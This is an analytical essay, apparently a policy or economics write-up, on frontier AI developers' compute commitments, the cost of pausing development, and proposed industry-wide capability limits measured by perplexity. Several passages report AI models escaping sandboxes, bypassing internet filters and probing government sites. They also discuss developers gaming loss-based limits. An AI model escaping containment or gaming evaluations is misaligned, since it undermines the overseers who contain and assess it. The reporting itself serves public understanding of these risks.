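The first row is a lower limit because it assumes that all $213.8 billion of cancellable or conditional spending would have fallen before 2031. The last row is an upper limit because some of the extra payments will probably come in 2031 or later. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already about $80 billion in October 2026. On these figures, its contracts require average annual sales between their present level and nearly three times that. They do not require another tenfold increase, but because the payments rise over time, Anthropic would need more than these averages by 2030.

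The contracts also require developers to pay for computing capacity, but not to train new models. Anthropic could use all of its chips to serve customers if there were enough demand. But long leases probably encourage more development, because cancelling a training run saves little when the company owes the rent anyway. Experiments on chips that customers don't need cost almost nothing extra.

Anthropic also took on most of these obligations recently and by choice. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. Its leases that had not yet begun grew more than sixfold, to $321.4 billion. Anthropic cannot shrink quickly because of the contracts it has already signed, but its decision to keep signing larger ones needs another explanation.

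OpenAI may have much less room. To cover compute spending of $214 billion a year, its revenue would have to grow to more than five times its annualized third-quarter level, even if it had no other costs. How much of that growth its contracts require depends on cancellation terms that OpenAI has not disclosed.

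## Whether a developer could stop, alone or together with its rivals

A developer's contracts do not oblige it to train new models, so it could stop development and live on revenue from its current model for as long as customers kept buying it.

### Selling the current model until customers leave

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a quarter and a gross margin of 40%, close to OpenAI's position in 2026, and stops all development. Its rivals carry on, and its revenue halves every two quarters, so each quarter brings in about 71% as much as the one before. Gross profit is $4 billion in the first quarter, $2.8 billion in the second and $2 billion in the third. Over the model's remaining life it adds up to

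$4 billion / (1 − 0.707) ≈ $13.7 billion.

More generally, a gross profit that starts at *G* a quarter and halves every *h* quarters adds up to *G* / (1 − 2^(−1/*h*)). The developer would still need staff to run and sell the model. If those staff cost $1 billion a quarter, the developer should close once gross profit has fallen to that level, which takes two halvings.

| Revenue halves every | Total gross profit, $ billion | Time until closure | Profit after staff costs, $ billion |
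|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarter | 8.0 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| 2 quarters | 13.7 | 1 year | 6.2 |
| 4 quarters | 25.1 | 2 years | 10.9 |
| 8 quarters | 48.2 | 4 years | 20.1 |

Nobody knows which row is right, because no developer with sales on this scale has stopped development and kept selling. The developer might also do better by spending a little on updates. If another $1 billion a quarter lengthened the halving time from two quarters to eight, its final profit would be $8.1 billion instead of $6.2 billion.

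OpenAI's shareholders would object in any case, because they have paid almost entirely for models that do not exist yet. The October funding round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, and the $13.7 billion it would earn if it stopped is about 1% of that. The same is true of Anthropic's investors, although Anthropic would do better because of its higher margin. With revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter, a gross margin of 85% and the same rate of decline, it would earn about $49 billion, or 3% of its value when it listed.

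The table also assumes that the cost of serving customers falls along with revenue. The developer in the example spends $6 billion a quarter on inference. If it has a take-or-pay contract for that amount with three years left, it owes $72 billion, but its revenue over those years is only $33.6 billion. Serving the remaining customers would take $20.2 billion of the compute, leaving $51.8 billion to sublet. The developer would have to recover 74% of what it pays for the spare capacity to break even before staff costs. If it had rented another $72 billion of compute for development, it would have to recover 89%.

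Subletting on those terms was realistic for most of 2026, when chips were scarce. It would have been harder in late November, after rents for some chips had fallen by a fifth or more, and harder still if several developers stopped and tried to sublet at once.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. It first did so in July, after news of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers train and test models, and that OpenAI moved resources into safety work.

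In September another AI agent got past a sandbox's internet filters and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI again halted training and testing of its newest models, but ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

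*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The direct cost was probably modest, and the delay to the next model may have mattered more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and split its compute roughly evenly between development and inference in 2025. If that split held in 2026, stopping all development for 11 days would idle about $750 million of compute, and OpenAI stopped only part of its development.

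OpenAI's revenue still rose by about half in the third quarter. That is weak evidence about longer pauses, because customers were buying models OpenAI had already trained. If a pause reduces sales, the drop should appear months later, when the next model would have come out.

### Renting the chips to a rival

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that SpaceX's xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in 2025. At the end of 2025, xAI was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, the fewest of the five leading American developers, so Colossus 1 alone was about half of its capacity.

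The agreements have since grown, and will be worth about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is running, nearly as much as OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue. Patel puts SpaceX's rents at $25–40 million a year per megawatt, which is higher than the $18–27 million of revenue that Anthropic earned per megawatt across all its compute in the first half of 2026. During the shortage, an owner of chips could earn more by renting them to a frontier developer than by competing with it.

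In return, xAI gave up research it could have done on those chips and strengthened a competitor. The income is also insecure, because Anthropic can end the agreement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. xAI is still competing. Epoch AI reported that xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than twice what xAI used in total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily lease out their compute as xAI did, because they rent most of it and would earn only the difference between the market rent and the rent they pay. xAI's leases also did not reduce the industry's spending, since Anthropic uses the chips for the same purposes.

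### Following at a distance

Chinese developers show that a company can stay a few months behind the frontier while spending far less than the leaders. In 2025, Minimax and Z.ai each spent at a yearly rate of only 1–2% of OpenAI's, and Z.ai has since released GLM 5.3, which competes with Anthropic's models for coding work.

Spending less has not made these companies profitable. According to their listing documents, Minimax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai about $27 million in the first half of the year. Minimax spent roughly $6 for each dollar of revenue and Z.ai roughly $11, compared with $2.60 at OpenAI. Both risked far less money than OpenAI, but they sold open-weight models, which rarely earn a high margin for long.

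American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so their low spending was not entirely a choice. They also benefit from the leaders' spending. A follower can see which methods worked, avoid some failed experiments and learn from the answers of released models. If every developer followed, nobody would be left to learn from and the savings would shrink.

Microsoft chose for a time to trail the leading developers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, told CNBC in April 2025 that staying three to six months behind the frontier was cheaper, and that Microsoft aimed to be a close second. It could wait because it sold OpenAI's models in the meantime, though that left it dependent on OpenAI. Their contract had also restricted Microsoft's own work on the most advanced systems. A new agreement removed that restriction in October 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence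 team within weeks.

Some smaller companies have stopped developing frontier models altogether. Inflection AI released a model close to GPT-4 in March 2024. Later that month Microsoft hired Suleyman, then Inflection's chief executive, and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, but Inflection lost the team that could have built a successor. Character.AI gave up training its own large models after a deal with Google that August, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Its founders went to Google, and the company kept its chatbot app running on models that others had trained.

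Both companies left on tolerable terms because a much larger company wanted their researchers. OpenAI or Anthropic would have trouble finding a buyer at close to their present value.

### Limits that every developer would share

A developer that fears losing its customers could still agree to slow down if its rivals did the same. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

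OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out the proposal, also praises competition for driving progress and giving people choice. OpenAI wants developers to keep competing within the limits.

For a yardstick, it suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its average loss is

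*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's own results even though they would help competitors see where it stood.

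Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Loss describes the model only as it was before that stage.

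Anthropic's prospectus is less accommodating than Kaplan's reply. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work there regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also describes automated AI research as essential to beating rivals, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks lawmakers for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to every developer but not one that applied only to itself, as a developer in the two-developer game would.

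Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The leading developer has more to gain from slower progress, because its current model would stay ahead for longer. But Altman and Musk responded favourably to the call, although neither of their companies was in the lead at the time.

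### Whether limits would reduce spending

A limit on perplexity would restrict a small part of what developers pay for. Patel estimates that a developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute spends $1 billion of it on developing the model it will sell and $5 billion on research. If the developer could not train a model with lower perplexity, it might save some of both. It could instead move all of that compute to reinforcement learning, or let its existing model reason for longer before each answer.

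Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would remain under a cap. He compared open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity, and found that their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If the same held for closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if developers put all their effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

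Much of the spending would therefore probably move to inference. Reinforcement learning itself uses a lot of inference, because the model has to produce many answers for the software to score. With longer reasoning, developers would pay less up front for a better model and more each time a customer used it. That could help smaller developers, which can't afford the largest training runs but can charge customers for extra reasoning.

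Slower progress would also help developers' finances directly. If agreed limits doubled a four-month tenure like GPT-5's, a similar model would come close to earning back its cost. Its developer would benefit, though, only if it did not spend the extra months' budget on something else.

A limit on compute would reduce spending more directly, but it would control capability less well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who preferred perplexity to compute as a guide because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A developer under a compute limit could keep building better models by improving its methods, and pay for good researchers would probably rise.

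### Checking compliance, and competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A common limit on loss would need a common test text, which evaluators would have to keep secret. Even then, a developer could cheat by making its model worse at that kind of text. Evaluators would have to detect this concealment, but most AI tests guard against developers that exaggerate what their models can do.

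Evaluators inside the companies could check training records as well as test results. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them. Watching data centres from outside would be less useful, because satellite images can show that a company has a gigawatt of capacity but not whether it uses the chips to train a new model or to answer customers.

A limit would also have to cover China, or last only as long as the American lead. Chinese open-weight developers are now about four months behind. If the leaders slowed to half their present speed and the Chinese developers maintained theirs, the Chinese developers would catch up in eight months. However, they might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but afterwards told reporters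 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay better products can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Arguing that such an agreement makes people safer may not help. In 1978, the US Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

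Developers would be legally safer if each adopted a limit on its own. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would do this by committing itself to "common limits". But if they settled those limits together in private, a court might still find that they had made an agreement. A law imposing the limits would avoid most of this problem, and American companies are generally free to lobby for one together. The law would also bind developers that would rather not join.

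### Commercial pressure and safety work

Developers say that competition makes safety work harder. In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the pressure "to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible", and that Anthropic's safety work added to its difficulties (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute.

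The pressure comes partly from how quickly models are replaced. If a flagship model lasts three months, a safety test that delays its release by three weeks takes up almost a quarter of that time. The same delay would take up only 6% of a year. Slower releases would therefore reduce what developers lose by testing thoroughly, even if they spent no more on it.

The usual argument against stopping is that revenue pays for safety research and gives a careful developer influence over the others. Anthropic argues in its published principles for Claude, quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei says that rivals copy good practices when those practices help Anthropic recruit. He tells new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to explain this to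 the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Some evidence suggests that profitable products and safety work can coexist. 北京商报 reported that after Claude models escaped from sandboxes during outside tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. A company with little revenue might not have been able to spare the engineers. But Anthropic made these changes after the escapes, so they do not show that it was spending enough on safety before.

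Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a developer that races to set a good example also makes everyone else race. He points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without being in first place, though less strongly. A close second would also have revenue to spend on safety research, but it would have less access to the most capable models, and some dangers may appear only in those.
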